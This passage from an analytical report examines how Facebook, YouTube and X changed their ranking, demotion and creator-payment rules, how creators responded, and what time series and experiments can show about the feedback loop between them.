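Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, accused the Journal of cherry-picking from leaked material. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) argued that some proposed fixes would do more harm than good, so rejecting one does not mean ignoring the research behind it. That is a fair point about any single proposal, but it is less convincing about the angry reaction, because the eventual fix did not reduce users' activity.

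In a memo to staff, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, Facebook argued that ranking on one platform could not explain polarisation across society. Polarisation in the United States began rising decades before social media, and it has fallen in some countries where social media use is high. These facts count against the claim that Facebook is the main cause. But a ranking change could have little effect on a whole society and still give a Polish party an incentive to attack its rivals more often.

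A study linked Facebook's 2018 ranking change to higher engagement with local Republican parties' posts. Meta called the finding "implausible" because the change had reduced the amount of public content people saw, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. Kevin Reuning, one of the researchers, acknowledged that they could not identify the cause without access to the algorithm. However, Meta's objection doesn't account for how exposure is divided among posts. If Facebook cuts political pages' total exposure but gives a larger share of what remains to posts with many comments, parties have a stronger reason than before to provoke comments.

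Senators also asked Meta how it measured meaningful interactions and whether content that makes people angry gets more engagement. Meta gave no formula or result. It described only its intentions, replying that its systems "are not designed to reward provocative content", and didn't address the link between provocation and engagement that Zuckerberg described in 2018.

Meta also told the senators that promoting such content would be self-defeating, since unhappy users would be less likely to return. This would be a balancing loop, but a slow one, because a post collects comments within hours, while a user may take months to give up on Facebook.

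### The log of demotion rules

Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines* list the kinds of content it demotes. The company told the Senate that it demotes them partly to encourage creators to invest in better work. The guidelines include a log of changes from December 2021 to July 2025. In that time, Meta added one guideline and removed 23, not counting three that it merged into one. For seven of the removals, it said only that it had stopped demoting the content or using the signal. It gave no reason for another 13, all made in July 2025.

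In October 2023, Meta removed its guideline on borderline content, saying it now used a "personalized ranking approach". Zuckerberg's 2018 plan relied on a penalty that grew as a post came closer to breaking the rules. If the penalty now depends on the viewer, a creator whose followers enjoy provocative posts may lose less reach. The log does not include the size of the penalty before or after the change, so the effect on incentives is unknown.

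Some rules changed with outside events. In March 2022, Meta added demotions for false claims about Covid-19, and by June 2023 it had stopped reducing the distribution of Covid-related content globally. The end of the Covid-19 emergency is a simpler explanation for this reversal than any reaction by creators.

The log is also unreliable for dating changes. In October 2024, Meta recorded that it had not demoted fake accounts since 2022, a change the log had missed. An outsider who used the log to date a ranking change could have been wrong by two years.

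### Looser speech rules and a spam crackdown

In January 2025, Meta loosened its rules on speech. Its announcement, transcribed by Hendrix, ended fact-checking by outside organisations in the United States. Instead, users would write "community notes", which would be attached to a post when people who usually disagree find the note accurate. Meta also dropped some restrictions on discussing immigration and gender, and limited its automatic filters to illegal content and serious violations. It would act on lesser violations only after a user reported them. It would also start recommending political posts again.

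*To Evaluate Meta's Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation*, an essay from that month, argued that the change in recommendations would matter more than the end of fact-checking. It cited an estimate that fact-checkers completed only 302 checks in the United States in January 2020. That number understates their influence on creators. Meta told the Senate that a false rating reduced a post's distribution, and that Pages that repeatedly shared such material, including near-identical copies, could lose reach and income for 90 days. Ending the programme in the United States removed the ratings that triggered these penalties.

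*Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported a later finding by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. An increase fits Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' finding that deleting comments made the people who wrote them less likely to break the rules again. But a comparison over time can't separate the effect of looser rules from the effects of changes in the news or in who was commenting.

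Meta tightened its spam rules while it was relaxing its speech rules. In April 2025, Meta complained in *Cracking down on spammy content to make it easier to break through* (2025) that some accounts gamed the algorithm to gain views, followers or money. Meta's *Cracking Down on Spammy Content on Facebook* (2025) lists the penalties as lower exposure and less income. The targets included posts with excessive hashtags or captions unrelated to the content, according to Nolan's *Mark Zuckerberg wants to bring back the 'OG' Facebook experience* (2025).

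The crackdown was partly a response to gaming, but Nolan also connects it to Zuckerberg's goal of restoring the original Facebook experience and his long-standing worry that Facebook was losing cultural relevance. In 2022, Zuckerberg had suggested deleting everyone's friend list and making them start again.

### A rule that went away and came back

Meta's treatment of copied videos looks most like a cycle:

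| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 2021 | Meta adds a guideline on demoting Pages that post videos they did not mainly film or produce |
| October 2023 | Meta removes the guideline and says it no longer demotes these Pages |
| July 2025 | Meta announces that accounts which repeatedly reuse others' videos, photos or text will lose reach on everything they share, and lose payments for a period |
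| March 2026 | Meta tightens its definition of original content |

The 2025 version covered photos and text as well as videos, and added demonetisation to the original penalty of demotion. Meta's *Combating Unoriginal Content to Protect and Elevate Creators* (2025) also promised to demote duplicate videos themselves. It told creators where to check whether they risked a penalty and advised them, among other things, to avoid other apps' watermarks and use no more than five hashtags. Creators who see that they are at risk can adapt by making their own videos or by disguising copies better.

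A feedback loop may explain why Meta brought back a stronger rule. After October 2023, copying reduced creators' exposure less than before, so more creators may have copied and users may have seen the same clips repeatedly. Meta did complain in its July 2025 announcement that the same memes and videos kept reappearing, but it gave no figures there on how much copied video people saw before, during and after the gap between the two rules.

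The reward for copying had also risen because, in 2024, Meta combined several payment schemes into one that pays for the performance of public videos, photos and text posts (Cinque, 2026, *Why Meta is paying for controversial content*). Copying could have increased after this change even if the 2021 rule had stayed in force.

The log makes the sequence harder to interpret. On 2 July 2025, twelve days before it announced the new penalties, Meta removed guidelines on unoriginal news articles, websites with little original content, and Pages that its software predicted to be spam. It also removed the *Inauthentic sharing* guideline, which covered networks of seemingly independent Pages that spread the same post to boost its views. The April crackdown had targeted similar behaviour. Meta had probably not decided to tolerate all of this. It may have moved some rules into other policies or ranking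 models, but it did not say so in the log. By August 2026, the log still had no entry for the new penalties.

Meta's *Rewarding Original Creators on Facebook* (March 2026) reports that views of original Reels, Facebook's short videos, and time spent watching them roughly doubled in the second half of 2025 compared with a year earlier. Meta did not say how much total viewing of Reels had grown, so the share going to original work may have risen by much less. Ranking can also raise views of original videos without anyone making more of them. The number of original and copied videos uploaded would be better evidence of how creators responded.

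Under the tighter definition, a video doesn't count as original if the creator has only added a border, captions or facial reactions to someone else's video. These edits are easy to make, and a copier might use them to get round a rule against exact duplicates. Each clarification helps honest creators follow the rule, but copiers can also learn from it how much they need to change.

### Payments and labels in 2026

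Meta continued to pay creators for attention while it tightened its demotion rules. Facebook paid creators nearly $3 billion in 2025, and in March 2026 it said it would put more emphasis on longer watch time and on views that meet its conditions. According to Cinque, an investigation by ABC News Verify in Australia found that Facebook had paid accounts with reported white nationalist, neo-Nazi or anti-vaccine links. Some of their posts appeared to break Meta's payment rules. "Meme factories" in countries such as Indonesia and India produce posts for pages that support One Nation, an Australian party, without really knowing who its leader is. These creators are probably motivated by money rather than political conviction.

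Docot (2026) argues in *Truth, a casualty in Meta's content monetization program* that corrections of AI-generated disinformation arrive after its creators have earned their money. A later penalty must cost creators more than they have already made, or they can treat it as a business expense.

On 2 December 2026, Meta announced limits on the reach of realistic AI-generated posts whose creators have not labelled them. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook expands AI disclosures*, reports that Facebook will notify these creators, who can then add a label or ask for a review to become eligible for recommendations again. Repeat offenders face restrictions on their whole profile or Page. Creators can easily add a label and keep making the same videos, so the rule mainly encourages disclosure. It also depends on detection, since creators face no penalty if Meta's software misses their unlabelled videos.

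### Why the rules changed

The evidence that creators' behaviour led Facebook to change its rules is strongest for the 2018 ranking weights. In the documents, Facebook's staff described how publishers and political parties were responding to the weights, identified the parts of the formula they thought were responsible, and proposed cuts. The company made some of those cuts. For copied videos, the only evidence of feedback is the order of events.

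Politics clearly influenced the January 2025 changes. Zuckerberg called the recent elections a "cultural tipping point", and Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the new president gave the company an opportunity to reset. Zuckerberg also gave reasons that fit a feedback loop. He said filters were removing too many harmless posts, and that users who had once asked for less politics now wanted it back. The announcement contains no data on either point, so it is hard to tell whether these concerns caused the changes or Meta used them to justify a decision it had already made.

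Changes in leadership may also have contributed. Kaplan had replaced Clegg as head of global affairs, and Meta had added three board members the day before the announcement. However, Zuckerberg was in charge throughout, and Kaplan said that decisions at Meta come from Zuckerberg.

Saving money is a plausible motive, but there is less direct evidence for it. Community notes rely on users' unpaid work, and waiting for reports of minor violations could reduce the number of posts that staff review. Meta publicly cited moderation mistakes and free expression, not savings, as its reasons.

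## Payment rules on YouTube and X

YouTube publishes the requirements a channel must meet to earn advertising revenue, whereas Facebook doesn't reveal how heavily it demotes a post. YouTube has raised and lowered these requirements several times since 2007, usually giving a reason. X began sharing revenue with creators in 2023 and changed the terms repeatedly in 2026.

### YouTube's entry requirements since 2007

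Most rows in the table describe changes to the YouTube Partner Program. The last column gives the response that YouTube, researchers or journalists have reported, and the row below gives the correction that followed.

| Announced | Change | YouTube's stated reason | Creators' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2007 | YouTube selects popular users as partners, then takes applications from December | Rewarding people who build lasting audiences | More than 100 users join before applications open to everyone |
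| April 2012 | Uploaders in 20 countries can join | Helping many more creators to earn | Some people re-upload others' videos for money |
| April 2017 | 10,000 lifetime views before a channel can show advertisements | Copied videos and impersonation | Google still reports spammers gaming the program |
| January 2018, enforced on existing partners from February | 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of watch time in 12 months | Spam, and advertisements beside unsuitable videos | Complaints, and fewer uploads from channels that lose access |
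| September 2022 | Alternative route through Shorts: 1,000 subscribers and 10 million views in 90 days | Letting creators earn in any format | Unclear |
| June 2023 | Tips and memberships from 500 subscribers | Earlier income for small channels | Unclear |
| July 2025 | Clearer rule against paying for mass-produced videos | Spammy, repetitive or low-effort content | Questions about whether AI tools are still allowed |
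| January 2026 | Removal of 16 large channels | "AI slop", meaning low-quality AI-generated content | Creators who stay off camera say they are losing reach |
| August 2026, effective February 2027 | 8,000 hours or 20 million Shorts views for new applicants | Growth of the site, and very small payouts | Too early to tell |
| October 2026 | Less reach for channels that mainly re-upload Shorts | Better viewing, and growth for original creators | Too early to tell |

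YouTube initially chose the members of its Partner Program itself, inviting a few of its most popular users, including Smosh and Lonelygirl15, to earn from advertisements as professional studios already did (YouTube, 2007). In December 2007, it opened applications and judged applicants by the size of their audience and their record of following the rules (*Partner Program Expands*). Zack (2009) explained on Google's blog that users in the United States could now also earn from a single popular video without joining the program. On 12 April 2012, YouTube began letting uploaders in 20 countries become partners by enabling payments and earning from at least one video.

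Open entry also let people collect advertising revenue by re-uploading other creators' work, as YouTube (2017) reported in April 2017. A new tool for reporting impersonators had already helped YouTube close hundreds of thousands of channels. It now also required a channel to have 10,000 lifetime views before earning advertising revenue. YouTube said this threshold would give staff enough information to check a channel and would have minimal impact on newcomers.

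The 10,000-view requirement lasted nine months. After the advertiser boycott of 2017, Google (2018) decided that views alone were a poor test and replaced them with subscribers and watch time, which it called "hard-to-game" signals. According to Abou El-Komboz and colleagues, a view at the time required at least 30 seconds of watching, so a channel could reach 10,000 views with as little as 83 hours of watch time, spread over any number of years. The new rule required 48 times as much watch time within a single year. YouTube gave up little of its reach for advertisers, because the channels that met the new requirement accounted for more than 95% of it.

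Creators' response to the 2018 change is the best documented in the table, because the German study measured the drop in uploads among channels that lost access. The same researchers summarise press reports of creators' complaints. Some creators minded the lost income, others felt the company had treated them unfairly, and others concluded that it now cared more about its stars. YouTube (2018) had stressed that little was at stake, since 90% of the affected channels had earned less than $2.50 in the previous month.

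YouTube then loosened its rules twice. In September 2022, it announced a separate route into the program for creators of Shorts, its short videos. In June 2023, as Sato reported for The Verge, it began letting smaller channels earn from paid chat, tips, memberships and shopping. YouTube's help page lists the requirements as 500 subscribers, three uploads in the past 90 days and 3,000 hours of watch time in a year, with an alternative for Shorts. These channels still got no share of advertising revenue.

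### Doubling the hours

In its August 2026 announcement, YouTube described its changes as the first significant ones since 2018, leaving out both of these steps. From 1 February 2027, new applicants will need twice as much watch time or twice as many Shorts views. They will still need 1,000 subscribers, according to a graphic in Google's *New Opportunities to Earn and Changes to the YouTube Partner Program*.

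Qualifying with longer videos takes far fewer views than qualifying with Shorts. If people watch for four minutes on average, 8,000 hours of watch time is 120,000 views a year. A Shorts channel needs 20 million views in 90 days, or about 222,000 every day. A newcomer who could make either format therefore has a strong reason to qualify with longer videos.

Existing partners are exempt from the new entry requirements, but they will earn from Shorts only while they have at least 10 million Shorts views in the previous 90 days. They will also face activity checks, according to Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Updates Partner Program Terms & Shorts Payout Rules*.

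In *YouTube announces changes to creator monetization*, Hutchinson (2026) reports that Amjad Hanif, YouTube's vice president of creator product, said the company wanted creators to earn a meaningful income and not just "a few cents for that month". This reason applies better to Shorts than to long videos. Abou El-Komboz and colleagues cite an informal estimate that creators earn $3 to $5 per 1,000 views. If each view lasts four minutes, a channel with 4,000 hours of watch time a year has 60,000 views, worth $180 to $300. From February, a new channel of that size will have to double its audience before it can earn this money.

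Creators can respond to the rule before it takes effect. Existing partners are exempt, so a channel with 5,000 hours has good reason to apply by the end of January.

YouTube's entry requirement has gone up, partly down and up again, but this isn't clear evidence of the oscillation that late corrections can cause. In models of that oscillation, staff keep correcting the same problem, whereas YouTube gave a different reason for almost every change, from stolen videos to advertisers' complaints to tiny payouts. The changes from 2012 to 2017 fit a feedback loop best, although the correction took five years. Abou El-Komboz and colleagues trace the influx of bad actors to open entry, and YouTube gave copying as the reason for its next rule.

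### From views to watch time

Entry requirements determine who can earn, and YouTube's choice of metric influences what creators make. Before 2012, its search and suggestions promoted videos that attracted views. In a post explaining why it changed this, YouTube admitted that it had rewarded videos for getting clicks rather than for keeping people watching, and gave thumbnails that showed cleavage as an example.

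YouTube changed its suggested videos that March to favour watch time, and did the same for search in October. Suppose 1,000 people see the thumbnails of two videos. The first gets 100 clicks and people watch for half a minute on average, which makes 50 minutes of watch time. The second gets 60 clicks and people watch for four minutes on average, which makes 240 minutes. Ranking by watch time favours the second video even though it has fewer views. YouTube's actual measure also included what viewers watched afterwards.

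Creators responded within months. According to the same post, some had shortened their videos so that viewers would finish a larger percentage of them, while others had lengthened theirs to collect more watch time. YouTube warned that both tactics could backfire, since a short video doesn't necessarily lead to a long session and viewers may abandon a long one. The company didn't say how many creators had tried either tactic, but the post is direct evidence that they were changing their videos to suit what they believed the ranking measured, even when they had misunderstood it.

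Gutelle (2025), a journalist at the trade publication Tubefilter, recalls that watch time benefited gamers such as PewDiePie, as well as media companies with the resources to post long videos every day, while other individual creators struggled to keep up. The account is retrospective and gives no figures, but the mechanism is plausible because a gamer can produce an hour of video much more easily than an animator can.

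The effect on viewers is disputed. YouTube reported that total viewing time increased immediately. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that both views and total time had fallen since January, while the average time per video had risen from 3.39 to 3.95 minutes. Given that rise, total time would fall only if views dropped by more than 14%. The reports could both be right if they cover different months. In both, people clicked less and stayed longer, as YouTube intended.

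YouTube later used watch time in its payment rules as well as in ranking. It added watch time to the entry requirement in 2018, and now uses members' watch time and views to divide the creators' share of Premium subscription revenue.

### Counting a view from the first frame

On 24 August 2026, YouTube began counting a view as soon as a video starts to play. It had counted Shorts views this way since March 2025, according to PPC Land's *YouTube counts views from the first frame across all formats*. A preview that starts when someone's cursor passes over a thumbnail now counts as a view, even if the person never clicks.

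YouTube said creators found it confusing to have several counting systems and wanted to know their true exposure. It kept the old measure under a new name, "engaged views". YouTube (2026) explains that a view counts as engaged only if the viewer clicks or watches past the first few seconds, and that neither recommendations nor the rules for earning have changed.

It is unclear how long those first few seconds are. Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube is changing how it counts views*, says the old standard for ordinary videos was 30 seconds. Pixel Envy's *YouTube Will Mimic the Dishonest View Counts of Other Social Video Platforms* points out that many people cite this number but YouTube's help article on the subject doesn't state it. YouTube also says that a click counts as an engaged view as soon as the video starts. Under that definition, a misleading thumbnail can still collect engaged views,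 although people who leave at once lower the video's average watch time.

Suppose a video starts playing 100,000 times, 40,000 of these are engaged views, and it earns $200. Under the old system, its public count would be 40,000 and it would earn $5 per 1,000 views. Now the count is 100,000 and the rate is $2, but the creator still gets $200. Creators expected a similar drop in their rates when YouTube made the same change to Shorts, according to Digiday's *YouTube Shorts view count update wins over brands*. Most of the creators it covered thought the change would hardly affect their income or work, though some worried that high view counts would come to matter more than engagement.

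The objections in 2026 were stronger. Mendez reported in *YouTubers worry that a new policy will lead to more AI slop* that creators feared a flood of it. If YouTube's description is accurate, the new count affects neither payouts nor recommendations, so mass producers gain nothing directly from it. They could still gain through sponsors, who supply more of US creators' income than platforms do and may judge a channel by its public views. Hutchinson also expects the change to affect sponsorship deals. The count may influence viewers too, since they can see it, and in the Music Lab experiments showing people download counts made the songs' popularity more unequal.

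### Mass-produced video and creators who stay off camera

YouTube's July 2025 rule was partly a clarification. A YouTube staff member told creators that spammy, repetitive and low-effort content had always been ineligible for payment, according to Search Engine Land. She said creators could use AI tools if they added originality, voice or creativity. Her examples of inauthentic content were songs altered only in pitch or speed and videos that only read out other people's articles, neither of which requires AI.

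YouTube set out to discourage AI slop while promoting its own AI tools, and Android Central's *YouTube will help creators use AI in 2026* describes both as priorities for the year. Creators therefore have to work out how much of a video AI can make before YouTube considers it worthless. On the podcast TubeTalk, YouTube's creator liaison defined inauthentic content as content without unique value, which leaves a lot to the reviewer's judgment.

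In January 2026, YouTube terminated 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views (Constantin, 2026, *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*). They averaged about 2.2 million subscribers each, more than 2,000 times the entry requirement. Thresholds based on audience size can exclude small spammers, but even doubling the required watch hours wouldn't exclude mass-produced videos that attract millions of people.

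Some creators who never appear on camera say the crackdown has hurt them even though they make their videos themselves. Constantin writes that YouTube's ranking now favours on-camera hosts and penalises these "faceless" channels, but the creator liaison said on TubeTalk that faceless channels can succeed with a clear voice. A narrated history channel might lose reach because software misclassifies it as AI slop, or because hundreds of AI channels now compete for its audience. Neither these statements nor the complaints show how many human-made channels lost reach, or why.

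YouTube is also testing a survey that asks viewers to rate on a five-point scale how much a video seems like AI slop. This could correct a weakness of engagement as a measure, since people may watch videos they consider worthless. But even fairly accurate viewers could harm many honest creators. Suppose 100 of 1,000 videos are slop, and viewers identify 80 of them but also misjudge a tenth of the other 900. Of the 170 videos they flag, 90 would not be slop. Constantin reports that critics also worry Google will use the answers to train its own video models.

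The October 2026 change applies to copying with or without AI. YouTube said it would reduce the reach of Shorts that people re-upload without adding anything of their own (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube updates Shorts algorithm to put more focus on original content*). It says channels that "primarily" copy others will "likely" get less distribution, but it promises nothing about any single video. It also discourages minor technical edits and template-based changes, so it evidently expects copiers to try them.

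Rijo (2026), in *Re-uploaded Shorts lose reach as YouTube favours original clips*, notes that YouTube gave no start date, no permitted ratio of copied to original videos, and no way for a channel to check its status. Instagram looks at most of an account's recent posts over 30 days and lets the account see its status. Without a published ratio, copiers can't stay just inside the limit, but a channel that doesn't know why its views have dropped also can't tell what to change. In the Facebook comment study, hiding comments had no measurable effect on the people who wrote them, perhaps because many never noticed.

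### What X paid for

X initially paid creators a share of the revenue from advertisements in the replies to their posts, according to OpenTweet (2026), a software vendor. A creator could therefore earn more by starting an argument than by writing something people enjoyed but didn't reply to. Replies also helped a post's ranking, because X's score gives them much more weight than likes.

In October 2025, Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, said the company needed a different payment system, according to Muchai, in *X plans new creator payout system to reduce engagement spam, low-quality bait*. Muchai lists recycled memes, outrage and fake debates among the tactics that people used to generate replies and clicks. X made several changes the following year:

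| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| March | Engagement from a creator's home region counts for more |
| March | Creators who post AI-generated videos of armed conflict without saying so lose payments for 90 days, and permanently if they do it again |
| April | X reserves part of the revenue for original creators and pays aggregators less |
| July | Creators who repeatedly ask for engagement lose payments, and copied posts earn money for the original uploader |
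| September | A new program pays only for original content |

The Next Web's *X shuts down revenue sharing on September 7* says many people linked the regional weighting to reports that users outside the United States were behind dozens of popular pro-Trump accounts. The reason for the April change is better documented. Bier wrote publicly that payments should encourage "original, high-quality content", according to NBC News' *X slashes aggregator payouts to boost original creators*. Photographers and video producers had complained that large accounts were making money from their work, as The Desk's *X.com to revamp revenue-sharing program for content creators* (2026) reports.

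### Grok and the third request

On 16 July 2026, Bier announced that X would remove creators from the program if they solicited engagement three or more times, and would consider suspending their accounts. He gave the example of promising to follow everyone who replies. X uses Grok, its AI system, to find such posts, and Bier said it had become better at this (Hutchinson, 2026, *X updates its engagement bait detection*).

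How much this deters people depends on what share of requests Grok catches. If it catches one in ten, a creator can post an average of 30 by the third detection. If it catches half, the average falls to six. X gave no detection rate in the announcement.

A creator can also provoke replies instead of asking for them, for example by insulting every fan of a football club. The rule on solicitation doesn't cover this, and detecting it would require Grok to infer the author's intent.

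Bier also said X had detected 1.5 million stolen posts in a single payment cycle of about two weeks. But X didn't say how much copying took place before it started paying creators, so it's unclear from this figure how much of the copying the payments caused. A 1% error rate would have meant 15,000 posts were wrongly labelled as stolen. X redirects the earnings from copied posts to whoever it identifies as the original uploader, so a mistake can take money from the person who earned it and give it to someone else.

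### Payment for original posts

Three weeks later, X announced that it would end revenue sharing on 7 September. Under its replacement, the *Original Content Rewards Program*, X pays for "qualified impressions". An impression qualifies when a Premium subscriber views at least half of an original post in their main feed, and each subscriber counts once per post. Views from free accounts earn nothing, and according to The Desk, they didn't count under the old program either, at least by the end.

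To join X's payment programme, creators need a paid subscription, 500 verified followers and 500,000 views by verified users in 90 days, or about 5,600 a day. Views of their replies don't count towards this total, which removes one reason to comment under every popular post. But all members must subscribe, so their views of one another's posts can count towards their earnings. X bans artificial engagement, but it may have trouble telling creators who have agreed to view each other's posts from those who are simply interested in them.

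The new formula removes any direct payment for replies, but an indirect reward remains because predicted replies still raise a post's score and can bring it more of the views that earn money.

X also refuses to pay for posts that are only about how to make money on X. It gives no reason, but creators are probably writing such posts, since X would otherwise have little need for the rule.

X made these changes to attract good creators as well as to stop abuse. Advertisers had left X, rivals such as Bluesky were courting its creators, and stars such as MrBeast doubted they could earn much there, as Gutelle (2026) reports in *X replaces revenue sharing model with new program centered around original content*.

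The originality test could cost some honest creators their income. The Desk warned of wrongful demonetisation and complained that X's notice didn't define original content. X's help page does give examples. Changing a word or two or adding a filter isn't enough, but genuine commentary on someone else's work is. Many ordinary posts fall between these, such as a news clip with two sentences of explanation. X also denies payment for misleading content, and The Desk expects disputes when reviewers treat satire and opinion as false statements. Rejected applicants may appeal once. If they lose, they must wait 90 days before applying again, and miss about six payments.

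## What measurements can and cannot show about the whole loop

Platforms have tightened, loosened and retightened their rules. This could mean that they keep overshooting an equilibrium, or that outside pressure on them comes and goes. A list of rule changes looks much the same in both cases.

### Telling an oscillation from outside pressure

If the loop itself causes an oscillation, spam should fall below its usual level after a crackdown, rise above it and fall again. The length of each cycle should depend on the delay in the loop, and the swings should continue for a while even if nothing new happens outside the platform.

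A single rise and fall is weak evidence, because platforms tend to act when a problem is at its worst. If staff launch a crackdown in the month with the most complaints, complaints will probably fall the next month even if the crackdown does nothing.

The length of the cycle is more informative. In the earlier model of late enforcement, a six-month delay gives a 26-month cycle at the point where the system stops settling, and a two-month delay gives a 10-month cycle. Faster enforcement should therefore shorten the cycle, while a cycle that follows the election calendar would stay the same length. With a six-month delay, though, the two explanations are hard to tell apart, because US federal elections are 24 months apart. After three cycles, or more than six years, the predicted timings would differ by only six months.

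Elections change how platforms rank posts. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) describes 63 temporary changes that Meta made to Facebook's news feed around the 2020 US presidential election and later withdrew. *Advertising as governance* (Joseph and Bishop, 2024) argues that advertisers' pursuit of audiences also shapes platforms' decisions about rules. Laws take effect on fixed dates, whatever creators are doing. Owners can also change policy for political reasons, as Zuckerberg seems to have done, at least in part, in January 2025.

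Outside events can also keep a stable loop swinging. When moderators in the late-enforcement model remove half of the reported excess each month, a disturbance shrinks to less than 2% of its original size within a year. But if a new scandal or boycott hits every month or two, each one starts another fading swing, and together the swings look like a permanent, irregular cycle of about eight months. A chart would show repeated overshoot and a cycle length that depends on the delay, even though the loop would settle without new disturbances. Only a long period without such events could reveal this, and large platforms rarely have one.

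### A year of product-review searches

The closest thing to a measured cycle comes from web search, where site owners adapt to Google's ranking much as creators adapt to YouTube's. For *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues collected the top 20 results for 7,392 searches such as "best headphones" and "best anvils". They sampled once in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from late October 2022 to September 2023. They used Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes searches on to Google.

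Many product reviews earn money through affiliate links, which pay the site a commission when a reader clicks through to a shop or buys something. About 2% of pages in a large sample of the web contained such links, compared with 29% of Google results and 42% of Bing results. On average, higher-ranked pages had more of these links.

Bevendorff and colleagues judged it most likely that spam repeatedly enters and leaves search results, in what they called "breathing patterns", rather than search engines winning or losing against it. Spam sites tended to disappear after Google's updates, and sites that mass-produce reviews often vanished for a while too. In Google's results, the number of affiliate links on the most heavily linked pages fell sharply after September 2022 and again after updates in February and April 2023. Between updates, it slowly made a partial recovery.

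Affiliate spam on Google rebounded, but the evidence for an oscillation is incomplete. A partial rebound doesn't show that Google's corrections overshot. Each fall also coincided with a new ranking update, so the data don't show how spam would have changed without the update. Google may have timed the updates in response to spam, which would make them part of the loop, or it may have followed its own schedule.

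The link between updates and falls is also less certain than it looks. Google made eleven substantial updates during the study's 13 months. If each took two weeks to roll out and none overlapped, Google was rolling out an update about 40% of the time, so an unrelated fall could easily have coincided with one. The sharpest fall came between the first two samples, which were two months apart, with only one measurement before it.

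Other measures from the same searches did not rebound. The variety of words on a page, which the researchers used as a sign of quality, drifted downwards in all three search engines. On Bing, the number of affiliate links on the most heavily linked pages rose until about January 2023, then fell by almost 70% between February and August. Bevendorff and colleagues could not tell whether Bing had cracked down or benefited from Google's updates, which may have driven some spam sites out of business. If Google's updates were the cause, a rule change on one platform altered what creators supplied to another.

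New entrants may explain much of the recovery between updates, rather than the same site owners learning to get round the updates. Most of the review spam sites that the researchers identified were defunct by the last sample. The most common newcomers among the top 30 sites were magazines, which often ran low-quality reviews alongside their main articles. A model in which a fixed group of creators adjusts its content would leave out these entrants.

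### Three advertiser boycotts

*Advertiser-friendly production?* (Rasskazova, 2025) uses a longer series, covering 34.9 million videos that 81,963 English-language channels uploaded to YouTube between January 2016 and September 2019. Advertisers left YouTube in large numbers three times in that period, in March 2017, November 2017 and February 2019, and YouTube responded with new rules on which videos could earn money. Rasskazova tracked the number of videos, their length and the keywords that creators attached to them.

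The paper's abstract describes this plan but does not report how any of the three measures changed, so it is not yet evidence of a rebound, a drift or stability. Rasskazova's separate finding that affected creators uploaded 10% fewer videos a week covers only the first boycott, so it doesn't show whether their uploads had recovered by the second.

Even if uploads fell after every boycott and recovered in between, that would not establish an oscillation, since creators might react to each shock and then return to normal. It would be stronger evidence if uploads rose above their earlier trend during a recovery and then fell again before the next boycott. The boycotts were eight and fifteen months apart, and two intervals are too few to estimate the length of a cycle. YouTube also raised its entry requirements for payment in April 2017 and January 2018, soon after the first two boycotts, which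 makes the effects of the boycotts hard to separate from those of the new requirements.

Researchers could also disagree about whether boycotts count as outside shocks. The first was a reaction to extremist videos that creators had uploaded and that YouTube's rules had allowed to carry advertisements. A researcher who includes advertisers as a fifth party in the loop could interpret the same data as an oscillation rather than three unrelated shocks.

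### Toxic comments since 1989

Some online behaviour has changed little. *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time* (Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 500 million comments from eight platforms over 34 years. The oldest come from Usenet, a network of discussion groups that predates the web. The study used Google's Perspective software to estimate how likely a reader was to find each comment rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and counted comments that scored above 0.6 as toxic. Each range in the table spans different topics on the same platform.

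| Platform | Years | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Usenet | 1989–2005 | 5–9% |
| YouTube | 2006–2022 | 4–7% |
| Facebook | 2009–2017 | 4–6% |
| Twitter | 2010–2023 | 7–8% |
| Voat | 2013–2020 | 10–19% |
| Gab | 2016–2018 | 13% |
| Telegram | 2017–2022 | 2–12% |
| Reddit | 2018–2022 | 1–9% |

Avalle and colleagues found that longer conversations were more toxic in nearly every dataset, but toxicity did not usually rise as a conversation went on. Toxic conversations also lost participants at about the same rate as others. They conclude that human behaviour explains much of the pattern, whatever the platform.

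These results are evidence against a runaway effect in which engagement ranking makes comments steadily more toxic over decades. Usenet had no engagement ranking, yet its toxicity rates are close to those of YouTube and Twitter. Similar averages don't rule out that ranking increases toxicity, because moderation may have offset the increase. Voat and Gab, which Avalle and colleagues describe as unmoderated, had some of the highest rates. But Usenet was also unmoderated, so moderation can't fully explain the differences between platforms.

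The figures are also unsuitable for detecting cycles. They give a single average for each separate collection, and a two-year cycle would largely disappear in an average over seven years. About three-quarters of the comments come from a collection on Facebook news that ends in August 2016, before Facebook introduced its points for meaningful interactions. The study covers comments, not the posts that prompted them, so publishers could have written angrier posts without affecting the results much.

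### Why feed experiments leave creators out

Time series can include everyone's behaviour but rarely isolate a cause. Experiments on users' feeds can isolate a cause, but only among the people in the experiment. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed during the 2020 US election campaign. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. The researchers found no significant effect on affective polarisation (disliking supporters of the other party more than supporters of one's own).

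Creators had almost no reason to respond to this experiment, because nearly all of their audience still had the usual feed. Suppose a new feed gives angry posts 20% fewer likes. A creator would lose 20% of her likes on those posts if everyone had the new feed, but only 0.2% if 1% of her audience had it. If we extrapolate from the higher of Brady and colleagues' estimates (3% more outrage after a doubling of likes and shares), the 20% loss would lead her to express about 1% less outrage the next day. The 0.2% loss would lead to a reduction of less than 0.01%, which no experiment could detect.

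The chronological feed also contained posts by people who had spent years learning what the usual ranking rewards. The experiment therefore shows what happens when ranking stops selecting among those posts, but not what creators would post if everyone had a chronological feed.

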